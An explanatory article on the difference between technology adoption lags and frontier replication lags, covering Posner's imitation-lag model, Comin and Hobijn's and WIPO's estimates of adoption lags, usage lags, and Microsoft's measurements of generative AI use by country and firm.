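# Adoption lags and frontier replication lags in AI forecasts

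## When a technology is first used and when a rival can make it

Technology diffusion is the spread of a technology, or of the knowledge behind it, from the people who had it first to everyone else. Economists study it largely to explain differences in income between countries. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) progress use the same word for how quickly one AI developer catches up with another. These processes are separate, since a country can use a machine for decades before anyone there can build one, and a company can learn to build a machine that hardly anyone uses yet.

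The steam locomotive is an example of the first situation. Richard Trevithick, a Cornish engineer, ran one on rails in Wales in 1804. Japan opened its first railway line on 14 October 1872, with mostly British specialists and locomotives imported from Britain, according to the Nippon.com article *The Gift Locomotive That Charmed Samurai Japan*. A railway works in Kobe produced the first Japanese-built locomotive in 1893. A photograph of it, *Class 860 locomotive*, in the archive of Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers, is dated May 1893.

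The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in the country or firm being studied. For the locomotive in Japan, it was 68 years. The frontier replication lag (or replication lag) is the time between one developer reaching a level of capability and a rival reaching the same level. The frontier is the highest level any developer has reached by a given date, so it changes over time. Japan's first domestically made locomotive, built at Kobe, came 89 years after Trevithick's, but British makers had spent most of those years improving the design. Measured from the first engine Japan imported from Britain, which was built in 1871, the replication lag was about 22 years, provided that the Kobe engine was its equal.

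It is hard to say whether the Japanese engine was the equal of the foreign one. According to Cliffipedia's *JGR Class 860*, Richard Francis Trevithick, a grandson of the inventor, designed it, and foreign manufacturers supplied some of the parts. Its compound cylinders, which use the same steam twice, cut coal consumption by 15 to 20 percent, but the engine was difficult to handle and the works built only one. Japan had no locomotive manufacturer until 1896. A historian could defend either 1893 or 1896 as the date when Japan could make a locomotive, depending on how much foreign help they allow.

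The date of first use is also somewhat imprecise. The northern island of Hokkaido received its first locomotives only in 1880, according to MLIT, Japan's transport ministry, so the adoption lag there was eight years longer than for Japan as a whole. Knowledge of the steam engine arrived well before the railway. In 1853 Nakamura Kisuke watched a miniature steam engine running on a Russian ship off Nagasaki, and he later helped build a model based on what he had seen.

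### Posner's two delays

In 1961, trade economists drew the distinction between using a technology and making it. The standard theory of trade at the time, the Heckscher–Ohlin model, assumes that all countries have the same production techniques and trade because they own different proportions of land, labour and capital. Michael Posner, in *International trade and technical change* (1961), started from the fact that new products do not appear in every country at once. He imagined two countries with the same resources, where a firm in one brings out a new product that no one in the other can make for a time. That difference in knowledge is enough to cause trade, which lasts until the second country learns to make the product.

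Two delays govern what happens in the second country. The demand lag, which Posner wrote as λ, is the time that buyers there take to accept the foreign novelty as a substitute for what local firms sell them. The imitation lag, L, is the time until local firms make the product themselves. It has three parts:

L = l₁ + l₂ + l₃

Here l₁ is the foreign reaction lag, the time until local producers regard the foreign product as a likely competitor. The domestic reaction lag, l₂, is the time they take to respond to competition in their home market, and it is longer in less competitive industries. The learning period, l₃, is the time they need to master production. Imports begin when the demand lag λ ends and stop when the imitation lag L ends, so they last for L − λ.

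Suppose a firm in country A launches a new pump in 2000. Buyers in country B take two years to accept a foreign pump, so the adoption lag, λ, is two years and imports begin in 2002. Counting from the launch, B's own pump makers take three years to see the import as a threat, one more to respond and five to learn the technique. The replication lag, L, is therefore nine years, and B first makes the new pump in 2009, after using it for seven years. Someone who assumed that B could make the pump when it began using it would date that ability seven years too early.

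Imitation can also come before adoption. If B's buyers took ten years to start buying foreign pumps, its pump makers would have their own version on sale in 2009, before any foreign pump had sold there, and there would be no trade in pumps. Posner thought this a real possibility because producers may watch foreign developments more closely than buyers do, and may respond to a foreign competitor before it enters their market. In his model, buyers hesitate only over foreign goods. When buyers hesitate over a new kind of product regardless of who makes it, as many firms do with AI, rivals can match one another long before the product is widely used.

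Posner's argument was purely theoretical, as he acknowledged, and it rests on strong assumptions, including that every industry exists in every country. Without a pump industry, country B would lack the skills and equipment to imitate the new pump, so its learning period, and therefore its replication lag, would never end.

A leader can keep its lead even when the replication lag is short. Posner showed that if firms in country A innovate in one industry after another, with a new product every L − λ months, A's exports flow at a constant rate even though country B catches up every time. He also gave reasons why innovations might cluster in one place. A breakthrough tends to make related ones easier, production experience stays within the firm that gained it, and early success attracts investment that may produce further innovations. A foreign competitor without much money or optimism could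 give up before the cluster ends. But Posner noted that technical progress can also suddenly unseat an established leader when its results are open to everyone. Arguments about how long a technological lead will last are still mainly about the balance between private know-how and public knowledge.

The idea that a follower can advance without catching up is much older than Posner. Hufbauer (1970), in *The Impact of National Characteristics & Technology on the Commodity Composition of Trade in Manufactured Goods*, traced it to Josiah Tucker, an English clergyman who argued in 1758 that a rich manufacturing nation would keep its superiority over a poorer one even while the poorer one improved. Hufbauer himself wrote that early producers have easy access to foreign markets, while later ones need a cost advantage such as low wages. Vernon (1970), in *Introduction to "The Technology Factor in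 International Trade"*, remarked that politicians and businessmen had long seen technology's effect on trade, but economists had lacked a workable way to handle it. He singled out Posner's attempt at synthesis as "especially rich in insights".

The same set of dates can be used to measure either an adoption lag or a replication lag. Lake (1976), in *Transnational Activity and Market Entry in the Semiconductor Industry*, collected dates for some 20 semiconductor innovations and for the firms that sold them in Britain. He recorded how long after its first commercial appearance each device reached the British market, and the order in which firms entered. He counted a device as introduced only when firms sold it in commercial quantities, and left out trial offers. American companies were among the sellers, so the delay before a device reached Britain is close to an adoption lag. It shows when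 British customers could first buy the device, whoever made it. The entry dates of British firms are needed to tell when those firms had caught up.

In *The Role of Private Business in the International Diffusion of Technology* (1974), Mira Wilkins credited Posner with the first use she knew of the term "international imitation lag", and complained that other writers used "transfer", "diffusion" and "adoption" interchangeably. She wanted to reserve "diffusion" for cases in which nationals of the receiving country could and did use the technology in production. In her example of Indian cotton, one might measure the time from the first arrival of British machine-made textiles to efficient production in a mill with Indian owners, Indian managers and mostly Indian technicians, or to the point at which modern mills made half of India's cotton textiles. Both differ from the date on which Indians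 first wore British cloth. Wilkins also suggested testing who controls a technology by asking whether the business would fail if the foreign technicians left. The Kobe locomotive of 1893 might not pass this test, because its designer was British.

### Lag and gap

A lag is an amount of time, while a capability gap is the difference in capability between leader and follower at one date. People often treat the two terms as synonyms, but *The Perception of Technological Gap and Technological Lag* (Koenig, 1992) uses a numerical example to show why they should not. In the example, country A's technology doubles in capability every 5 years and country B's every 3⅓ years, and B starts 20 years behind.

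| Year | Country A (units) | Country B (units) | Gap (units) | Lag (years) | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 16 | 1 | 15 | 20 | 16 |
| 1980 | 64 | 8 | 56 | 15 | 8 |
| 1990 | 256 | 64 | 192 | 10 | 4 |
| 2000 | 1,024 | 512 | 512 | 5 | 2 |
| 2010 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

From 1970 to 2000, country B's lag falls from 20 years to 5, while the gap between the two countries grows from 15 units to 512. This continues until about 2005, when the gap begins to close. Koenig added that a real follower would probably slow down as it approached the leader, which would prolong the period in which the lag shrinks while the gap grows.

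The last column, which is not in Koenig's table but follows from his numbers, explains some of the paradox. A's advantage shrinks along with the lag when measured as a ratio, so the paradox arises only when the advantage is measured as a difference. Which measure is right depends on what a unit of capability is worth, and that is not obvious for AI, where capability usually means a score on some set of tests.

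Koenig's figures also show that "the lag in 1990" can mean two things. In 1990, B is at the level A had in 1980, a lag of ten years. B will reach A's 1990 level in late 1996, a lag of less than seven years. A replication lag always belongs to a particular level of capability, and no one can know the lag for the newest level until the rival reaches it. A published lag therefore describes a level that the leader passed some time ago.

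The faster a technology improves, the larger the gap a given lag implies. According to lecture slides from the University of Verona, if a technology improves at a constant rate g, a country that trails another by τ years needs e^(gτ) times as many hours of labour to make the same good. If capability doubles every D years, this ratio is 2^(τ/D). By Koenig's figure, hot-lead printing doubled in capability every 24 years, so a printer who was one year behind in technology had a capability gap of about 3 percent. With a doubling time of 5 years, a one-year lag means a gap of about 15 percent. With a doubling time of one year, the fast end of Koenig's range for information technology, a follower one year behind has half the leader's capability. If progress accelerates, the gap widens even when the lag stays constant.

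### Why AI forecasters need both

The replication lag affects who leads in AI and by how much. Many forecasts depend on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and on how fast it happens. If takeoff takes years, a rival a few months behind goes through it alongside the leader, but if it takes weeks, the leader might finish before the rival has begun. Some writers fear that the leader would then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. How worried to be about this depends partly on how quickly other developers can reproduce what the leader has, and so does what a developer or government would give up by slowing down.

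The adoption lag helps determine when a technology changes an economy. A laboratory's best model has no effect on output or employment in a country where no one uses it, and very little where only a few firms have tried it. The historian Stuart Bruchey, whom Wilkins quoted with approval, remarked that a technique's spread within a nation matters more for economic growth than its first appearance. The adoption lag ends at first use, so it covers only the start of the delay that matters to economists. The rest depends on usage intensity, or how much people use a technology once they have it.

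The two lags measure different things, so knowing one gives little guidance about the other. Several developers might stay within months of one another while hospitals, banks and ministries take many years to reorganise their work around any of the developers' products. A single developer might also keep its methods secret for years but start selling access worldwide in an afternoon. Adoption would then be fast and replication slow, much as with Posner's pump.

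Adoption lags and frontier replication lags are both called diffusion, so a forecaster looking for a diffusion rate could use either one. The best-known average in growth economics puts the adoption lag at about 45 years, across many technologies and countries. Current measurements put open-weight models (AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) months behind the frontier.

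## How economists estimate a country's adoption lag

The average of about 45 years comes from the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn. Their 2010 paper, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over the last two centuries. They inferred the dates of first use from statistics on how much of each technology a country used in later years, rather than looking them up. The 2008 draft, which has the same title, sets out the method in full.

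Earlier economists usually measured the spread of a technology by counting its adopters. In 1957, for example, Zvi Griliches tracked the share of American corn land planted with hybrid seed. Such counts require records on individual producers, which exist for few technologies and few countries. National totals, such as the tonnage of a merchant fleet or the number of cars in use, are much more widely available. A total shows how much of a technology a country has but not when the country began using it, so Comin and Hobijn needed a model to infer the adoption date from the total.

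### A cost of adoption, and no race

In the model, a technology is a group of production methods, such as the successive designs of the steamship, and each method comes in its own kind of machine. New methods appear all the time, each a little more productive than the one before. Nobody in the model invents them. They arrive at a steady rate from outside the economy, which is what economists mean when they call a process exogenous. A method that appears at date v has productivity

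Z(v) = Z₀e^(γv)

where γ is the rate at which productivity grows from one method to the next.

Every method is available to every country from the day it appears. Before producers in a country can use it, someone there has to pay a one-off cost to introduce it, and in return becomes the only supplier of the machine. The cost rises with the size of the market and with the country's barriers to adoption, b, a number that stands for whatever makes new technology expensive to introduce there. The cost is also highest for the newest methods and falls as a method ages. A would-be supplier therefore waits until the cost has come down to what the machine will earn. In the long run the wait is

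D = ((μ − 1) / (γϑ)) × ln(1 + b)

where μ depends on how easily one method can replace another, and ϑ on how fast the cost falls with age. A country without barriers (b = 0) has no lag. Barriers that quadruple the cost (b = 3) produce a lag twice as long as barriers that double it (b = 1), because ln 4 is twice ln 2. The size of the market drops out, since a larger market raises the cost and the earnings in the same proportion.

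The lag D is the age of the best method in use. If a technology begins in 1900 and a country has a lag of 20 years, the first version reaches the country in 1920, and in 1960 the best version in use there dates from 1940. D can describe both the delay before first use and the age of the best method only because Comin and Hobijn assume that it stays constant. They acknowledge that this assumption is the most important possible source of bias, since if a country's lag changed over time, the estimate would be biased towards the lag at the time of first use.

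In this model, a long lag means that adoption is expensive. The model has no inventor guarding a secret and no rival trying to reproduce the frontier, so it has no counterpart to Posner's imitation lag. The statistics fit the model because they count domestic and foreign machines alike. The figure for cars is the number in use, whoever built them, and the figure for aviation covers airlines registered in the country, whatever aircraft they fly. The figure for railways is the distance passengers travel, so a journey behind one of Japan's imported locomotives counts as much as a journey behind the engine from Kobe.

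*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) later used a simpler version that takes each country's lag for each technology as given, so it leaves out even the decision to adopt.

### Reading a date from the shape of a curve

A technology's productivity in a country grows for two reasons. Newer methods are better than older ones, and a wider range of methods is useful in itself. The gain from a wider range is large at first and then fades, because a third method adds a lot to a stock of two and very little to a stock of two hundred. Use of the technology therefore grows quickly just after adoption and more slowly later. Comin and Hobijn's estimating equation captures this with a logarithm:

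m = β₁ + y + β₂t + β₃[(μ − 1) ln(t − T) − (1 − α)(y − l)] + ε

Here m is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in the country in year t, for example the tonnage of its steamships. The logarithm of national income is y, and y − l is the logarithm of income per head. The constant β₁ sets the country's general level of use, β₂ is a steady trend, β₃ reflects how readily buyers switch between technologies, and ε is the error. Comin and Hobijn took μ = 1.3 and α = 0.3 from other evidence. T is the adoption date:

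T = invention date + D

The adoption date T affects the shape of the curve only through ln(t − T), whose slope is 1/(t − T). In 1960 the slope is 1/60 for a country that adopted in 1900 and 1/10 for one that adopted in 1950. By 1970 the slopes are 1/70 and 1/20, so the late adopter's slope has halved while the early adopter's has fallen by only a seventh.

An economist who does not know the adoption date can work backwards to estimate it. If growth halves between 1960 and 1970, after accounting for income and the common trend, then 1970 − T must be twice 1960 − T, so T is 1950. The level of use does not affect this estimate, because β₁ absorbs differences such as how many ships a country has.

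The method is much more reliable for recent adopters than for early ones. Suppose noise in the statistics makes each slope appear to fall by five percentage points less than it really did. The late adopter's slope then appears to fall by 45 percent instead of 50, which moves the estimated adoption date from 1950 to 1948. The early adopter's slope appears to fall by 9 percent instead of 14, which moves the date from 1900 to about 1860. Comin and Mestieri make the general point that data beginning long after adoption must include some of the curve's bend, or the adoption date cannot be distinguished from the trend.

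Comin and Hobijn estimated the equation for the United States first, then applied the American values of β₂ and β₃ to every other country, so that only β₁ and T could differ between countries. They chose the United States because they considered its data the most reliable and its economy the closest to the model's assumption of well-functioning markets. This method works badly for technologies with an unusual history in America. Passenger railways and telegraphs declined there late in the period, and for 20 of the 60 countries in the passenger railway sample, the American coefficients fit the data worse than a flat line would.

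For steam and motor ships, the estimated adoption dates are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Comin and Hobijn dated the invention to 1788, when the first American patent for a steamboat design was issued, so the lags are 25, 80, 113 and 171 years. Argentina's date is later than America's because its tonnage grew faster in most years. Japan's tonnage grew faster still, so its date is later than Argentina's even though it had more tonnage. The equation fits three of the four countries closely but explains only 14 percent of the variation for Japan, which lost almost all of its merchant fleet in the Second World War.

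The estimated adoption date is when a smooth curve would have had to start, which can be far from the first recorded use. In the draft, the estimated lag for passenger railways in Japan is about 36 years shorter than the average of 101 years, which puts adoption around 1890, although the first Japanese line opened in 1872. Britain's estimated lag is five years longer than average, which implies that it adopted passenger trains around 1930, a century after inventing them. This is probably because the statistics start too late. Comin and Mestieri used a few rich countries together to fix the common coefficients, and for railways they replaced Britain with Germany because they had no data on the early spread of British railways.

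### The average and what it leaves out

The 2008 draft, which has the detailed results, gives an average of 47 years instead of 45, with a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39. A tenth of the estimates are 9 years or less, and another tenth are 101 years or more. Differences between technologies account for 54 percent of the variation and differences between countries for 18 percent, so knowing the technology helps more than knowing the country when estimating an unknown lag. The overlap between the two accounts for another 11 percent, and 17 percent remains unexplained.

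Countries' average adoption lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950. Comin and Hobijn noted that this cannot go on forever. In the draft, the internet, which they dated to 1983, has an average lag of eight years. If lags kept shrinking at the same rate from there, they would reach zero for a technology invented around 2002.

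Comin and Hobijn's average adoption lag excludes many of their estimates. Of 2,490 possible country-technology pairs, 1,278 had more than ten years of data. They dropped an estimate as implausible if it placed adoption more than ten years before the invention, and as imprecise if its standard error was too large. That left 836 estimates, or 65 percent of the 1,278. The draft's text and table differ slightly on how many were dropped for each reason. The text lists 394 implausible and 51 imprecise estimates, while the table lists 397 and 45. Only the table's numbers add up to 1,278.

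Most implausible adoption dates have one of three causes. The data may be too noisy to show a bend, or they may start long after adoption. In some countries, including African ones that went through decolonisation or civil war, use grew faster and faster, whereas in the model its growth slows. Implausible estimates are mostly for older technologies. For telephones, 66 of 142 countries had them, compared with one of 71 for personal computers and none of 60 for the internet.

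It is hard to know whether this raises or lowers the average lag. Comin and Hobijn suspected that their lags for poor countries were too short, because the missing estimates were often for old technologies that poor countries had adopted slowly. But the plausibility test removes only dates that are far too early, so a date that is far too late can stay in the sample if it looks precise.

The method also assumes that nothing else bends the curve, and screening cannot remove this problem. If a government subsidised electricity for a decade and then stopped, use would grow quickly and then slow down, and the equation would wrongly indicate recent adoption. Comin and Mestieri conceded that they could not rule out such cases. They did test whether the shape of the curve differs between countries by estimating β₃ separately for each one. In 94 percent of cases they could not reject a common value,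 and the lags estimated with common and separate values had a correlation of 0.93. Their average estimated lag, for 25 technologies in 139 countries, was 42 years.

### The 2026 re-estimate

The most recent estimates come from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and other intellectual property. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) applied Comin and Mestieri's method to 31 technologies in 139 countries. They added mobile networks, solar and wind power and electric cars to the older list. They kept 1,275 of 2,233 estimates (57 percent) and found an average lag of 41 years. The table shows the average lag in years for some of the technologies, with the number of countries in brackets.

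| Technology | Invention date | Comin and Hobijn, 2008 draft | Fink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 (54) | 119 (38) |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 101 (60) | 78 (32) |
| Telephones | 1876 | 54 (67) | 51 (49) |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 (93) | 49 (73) |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 (76) | 39 (60) |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 (70) | 14 (63) |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 (60) | 6 (43) |
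| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | – | 7 (43) |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | – | 2 (32) |
| All technologies studied | | 47 (836) | 41 (1,275) |

The overall averages are close, but both depend on how many old inventions are in the sample, so neither describes a typical technology. Fink and colleagues write that 53 percent of their observations concern technologies from before 1900. These older technologies make up 44 percent of the 1,275 estimates that enter the average, and their average lag is about 62 years. The average for everything invented since 1900 is about 24 years, and for the six digital technologies alone (mobile phones, personal computers, the internet and three generations of mobile network) it is about 10 years. A forecaster who wants a figure for generative AI, which spread to many countries within a month of its launch, could therefore take the overall average of 41 years or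 the digital average of 10 years from the same table.

The 15-year adoption lag in the WIPO paper's abstract looks like a mistake. According to the abstract, lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The only technologies in the sample from after 2000 are 3G and 4G, whose average lags of 7 and 2 years combine to about 5. The average for everything invented since 1950 is between 16 and 17 years, so the 15-year figure may be a mislabeled average for a longer period.

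The decline in adoption lags is well supported for older technologies. Fink and colleagues found that lags shorten by about 1.1 percent for each later year of invention, so they halve roughly every 62 years. The decline was faster in developing economies (1.2 percent a year) than in advanced ones (0.7 percent), which narrowed the difference between the two groups. For technologies invented after 1990 the rate is 5.7 percent, but this is based on three generations of mobile network and 90 estimates, only 12 of them from advanced economies.

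Very short lags need some caution, because countries that have not adopted a technology have no data to fit and drop out of the average. No lag for 4G could have exceeded 14 years, since the technology dates from 2009 and the data end in 2023. Lags also depend on what counts as use, and the 4G figures count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone that can connect to it.

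Some of the estimates may reflect when the statistics begin more than when use began. T can never be later than the first year of data, because the logarithm of a negative number does not exist. Fink and colleagues date electric cars to a General Motors prototype of 1973, and their median lag of 37 years puts adoption in 2010, the first year of their data on electric cars. The median for 4G also puts adoption in the first year of data, 2012. For tractors, the median, 90th percentile and 99th percentile lags are all 69 years, which puts adoption in 1961, when the United Nations' farm statistics begin. Tractors have more estimates than any other technology in the sample (86), and an average lag of 65 years.

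### Usage lags

A country's adoption lag for computers does not depend on how many it now has. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *World Technology Usage Lags*, instead measured the usage lag, which is how many years ago the leading country used a technology as intensively as a given country uses it now. They treated the United States as the leader and measured use per head. In 1990 Uruguay produced as much electricity per head as the United States had last produced in 1949, a usage lag of 41 years. In 2002 Spain had about as many personal computers per head as the United States had in 1989, a usage lag of 13 years.

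The calculation requires a long run of American data and a single observation for the other country. It needs no model, and it uses the invention date only to start the American series at zero where early data are missing. When the other country's level falls between two American observations, Comin and colleagues interpolate. If the United States used 100 units per head in 1940 and 200 in 1950, a country that uses 150 in 1990 matches the interpolated American level for 1945, so its usage lag is 45 years.

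Spain's usage lag of 13 years for personal computers and the average adoption lag of 14 years measure different periods. The adoption lag is the time from the invention of the personal computer in 1973 to around 1987, when the average country first used one. The usage lag counts back from 2002 to around 1989, when Americans had as many computers as Spaniards had in 2002.

Comin and colleagues introduced the measure partly to answer the economist David Weil, who doubted that technology could explain much of the income difference between rich and poor countries. Weil argued that if technology improves by 2 percent a year, India's low income would imply that it was using technologies the United States had used 100 years earlier, yet Indian firms plainly had computers and mobile phones. Comin and colleagues replied that how many they had also matters. In 1990, 70 of 112 countries had no more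 cars per head than the United States had in 1908, although almost all of the 70 had adopted the car long before 1990.

Later work separated usage intensity from the date of adoption. Comin and Mestieri found that adoption lags in rich and poor countries have converged over 200 years while usage intensity has diverged. On average, non-Western countries use a technology 47 percent as intensively as Western ones, after allowing for differences in income. Fink and colleagues estimated that usage intensity in developing economies is 53 percent of the level in advanced economies. Their figure is about 24 percent for cars and 50 percent for personal computers, but 135 percent for 4G, which is again measured by network coverage.

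A country has one adoption lag for each technology, but its usage lag changes from year to year and can grow. The average usage lag for electricity was 46 years in 1950, 52 in 1970 and 58 in 1990, although part of the rise may be because the later samples include more countries. A usage lag also depends on which country is chosen as the leader. In 2002, 32 of 145 countries had more mobile phones per head than the United States, and Comin and colleagues recorded their lag as zero because no year in the American data matched their level.

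## How fast countries and firms have taken up AI

By the strict definition, the adoption lag for generative AI is close to zero. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had users in virtually every country within days, according to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*. The telegraph and the car took around four decades to spread that widely. Rich countries also lost their usual head start over the global average, which WIPO puts at 20 to 80 years for older technologies.

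The near-zero figure depends on treating ChatGPT's release as the date of invention. The historical estimates often count from an earlier stage, as when Fink and colleagues date electric cars from a 1973 prototype. If the count started from GPT-3, an earlier language model that OpenAI published in 2020, the lag would be about two years for a country whose first users arrived with ChatGPT, the same as the average for 4G.

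WIPO says ChatGPT spread quickly because it needed only the internet, which most countries already had. Electric cars spread more slowly because they need charging stations, and genetically modified crops take 16.5 years on average to go from discovery to regulatory approval. Similar obstacles could slow an AI system that needs new machinery or a regulator's permission, so ChatGPT's speed is a poor guide to how soon hospitals will use AI to diagnose patients.

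Within countries, the share of people and firms using AI has grown much more slowly, and so has the depth of their use.

### Estimating the share of people who use AI

Microsoft regularly estimates what share of people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in a given period, for 147 economies. Misra, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe the method, which multiplies three quantities:

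AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of population with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

The first comes from telemetry, the usage records that Windows computers send to Microsoft, which show visits to 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. Misra and colleagues exclude anyone with less than 90 minutes of activity in a month. Those 90 minutes include all tracked activity, not only time spent on AI (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, 2026), so someone who opened ChatGPT once could count as a user.

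Many people choose not to send these records, particularly in parts of Europe. If a country's sharing rate α is below the global average ᾱ, Misra and colleagues blend its raw AI share γ with the global share γ̄:

adjusted share = (α/ᾱ) × γ + (1 − α/ᾱ) × γ̄

Suppose 60 percent of users worldwide send their records, but only 15 percent do in one country. The country's own figure then gets a weight of 15/60, or ¼, and the global figure gets the remaining ¾. If 40 percent of the country's users who send records have used AI, and the global figure is 20 percent, the country's adjusted share is ¼ × 40 + ¾ × 20 = 25 percent. The adjustment reduces the effect of small, unrepresentative samples, but it makes countries look more alike than they are.

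The second quantity is an index, although Misra and colleagues call it a share in their formula. They estimate the number of computers and tablets per working-age person, then rescale it so that the worst-equipped country scores 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile scores 1. They chose the floor of 0.1 because estimates for poor countries would otherwise be unrealistically low, so those estimates partly reflect that choice.

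For the third quantity, Misra and colleagues extend the estimate to phones by assuming that people split their AI use between phones and computers as they split their other web traffic. They then add the desktop and mobile shares and subtract their product to avoid counting people twice. If 20 percent of people use AI on computers and 15 percent on phones, the total is 20 + 15 − 3 = 32 percent. This is correct only if people who use AI on one device are no more likely to use it on the other. If half the phone users also used AI on a computer, the total would be 27.5 percent. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the real overlap is probably larger than they assume, which would make their estimates slightly too high.

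Other weaknesses lower the estimates. The estimates leave out AI features inside other software, such as office programs, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). Microsoft has also said it does not yet count some new AI services. The next edition will include more of them, which should raise China's figure in particular, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*.

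Countries with too little data receive a regional average, so in the mid-2025 figures Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and Sierra Leone all have a user share of exactly 8.71 percent. Coverage is also thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The method is therefore better for tracking one well-covered country over time than for ranking countries with similar shares.

### Where people use AI most

The figures below are percentages of the working-age population. They come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the latest edition, for the second quarter of 2026, as reported in Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18* and Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). South Korea's latest figure is from ETN.

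| Economy | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1 | 16.3 | 17.8 | 18.8 |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4 | 64.0 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 58.6 | 60.9 | 63.4 | 64.3 |
| France | 40.9 | 44.0 | 47.8 | 49.6 |
| South Korea | 25.9 | 30.7 | 37.1 | 40.6 |
| United States | 26.3 | 28.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| Global North | 22.9 | 24.7 | 27.5 | 28.8 |
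| Global South | 13.1 | 14.1 | 15.4 | 16.2 |

The United States leads in frontier models and AI infrastructure, but it ranked 24th in AI use at the end of 2025 and 21st in the second quarter of 2026. The exact rank means little, since only 1.5 percentage points separated it from 19th place in the 2025 figures. Its gap with France is stronger evidence of a real difference, because the adjustment for missing records would tend to lower the figure for a European country with heavy use. The sample leaves out people on Apple computers, so it could still understate American use if they use AI more than people on Windows do.

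Microsoft draws the same contrast in a British edition of its research, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says AI is causing a workforce rupture among British businesses*. It argues that most productivity gains will probably come from routine use of AI, and that Britain can benefit without leading in model development. Microsoft sells AI tools to businesses and governments, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the American figures support the narrower claim that building the best models does not by itself make a population use them.

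If the United Arab Emirates is the leading country, the United States would have a usage lag of about five years at its recent rate of growth, even though the technology's adoption lag was a matter of days. The Emirates' earliest figure in this series is 59.4 percent, for the first half of 2025. American use rose by 6.7 points over the following year, and at that rate it would reach 59.4 percent in about 2030. This projection is crude, since use rarely grows in a straight line and Americans may never use AI as widely as people in the Emirates do.

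Part of the reason may be that a technology can be available in a country before it is very useful there. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored 16 on a benchmark based on South Korea's university entrance exam. GPT-4o scored 75, and GPT-5 scored 100. Use in South Korea grew quickly after the better models came out. Microsoft attributes this partly to the models, and also to government policy and a craze for AI images in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Because all three were present during 2025, the data cannot show how much each contributed. For the Emirates, Microsoft points to a 2017 national AI strategy and to a survey in which about 67 percent of residents trusted AI, compared with 32 percent of Americans.

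In China, use of AI spread widely only after a domestic developer had caught up with foreign ones. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free chatbot and a model that could compete with the leading American systems. Misra and colleagues found that China's AI user share then rose from about 8 percent to 20 percent. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek has 89 percent of the Chinese market and 43 percent of the Russian one, and notes that it did best where American services face restrictions or access to foreign technology is limited. In these places, the replication lag helps determine how long people wait for a good product.

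Microsoft describes the divide between the Global North and the Global South as widening. In percentage points it did widen, from 9.8 in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later, but the ratio of the North's share to the South's barely changed, going from about 1.75 to 1.78. As in Koenig's example, whether the follower is falling behind depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or as a ratio.

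Internet access accounts for some of the divide. In the 15 economies with the lowest internet access, among those with their own estimates in Misra and colleagues' data, an average of 9 percent of working-age people used AI. Among people with internet access in those economies, the average was 23 percent, slightly above the 20 percent for connected people elsewhere. Misra and colleagues concluded that a lack of access holds these countries back more than a lack of demand does. However, their evidence comes from people with Windows computers, who are probably richer and better educated than those still offline, and they expect that newly connected people may take up AI more slowly.

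### How many firms use AI, and what they gain

Firms have been slower than individuals to take up AI. In US Census Bureau surveys, about 18 percent of firms reported using AI in November 2025 and 22 percent in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Both figures come from the same question, which matters because a firm that uses AI only to draft emails might say no if asked about producing goods and yes if asked about any part of its business.

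More than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, most American firms had still not adopted AI by the survey's measure. The median firm's adoption lag is therefore at least 43 months and still growing, compared with a lag of days for the United States as a country. At the recent pace of half a percentage point a month, half of firms would be using AI by early 2031.

Surveys of larger companies give much higher numbers than the Census figure. Misra and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 78 percent of companies used AI in at least one business function. The Census figure gives a corner shop the same weight as a supermarket chain, and most firms are small. A forecaster interested in total output would care more about large employers, while one interested in how many businesses have taken up AI at all would prefer the Census figure.

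Many companies use AI, but most do not yet report that it has affected their profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), up from 27 percent a year earlier. Only 37 percent of companies reported any effect on earnings before interest and tax, no more than in the previous year's survey. These figures are self-reported, and the effects counted could be very small.

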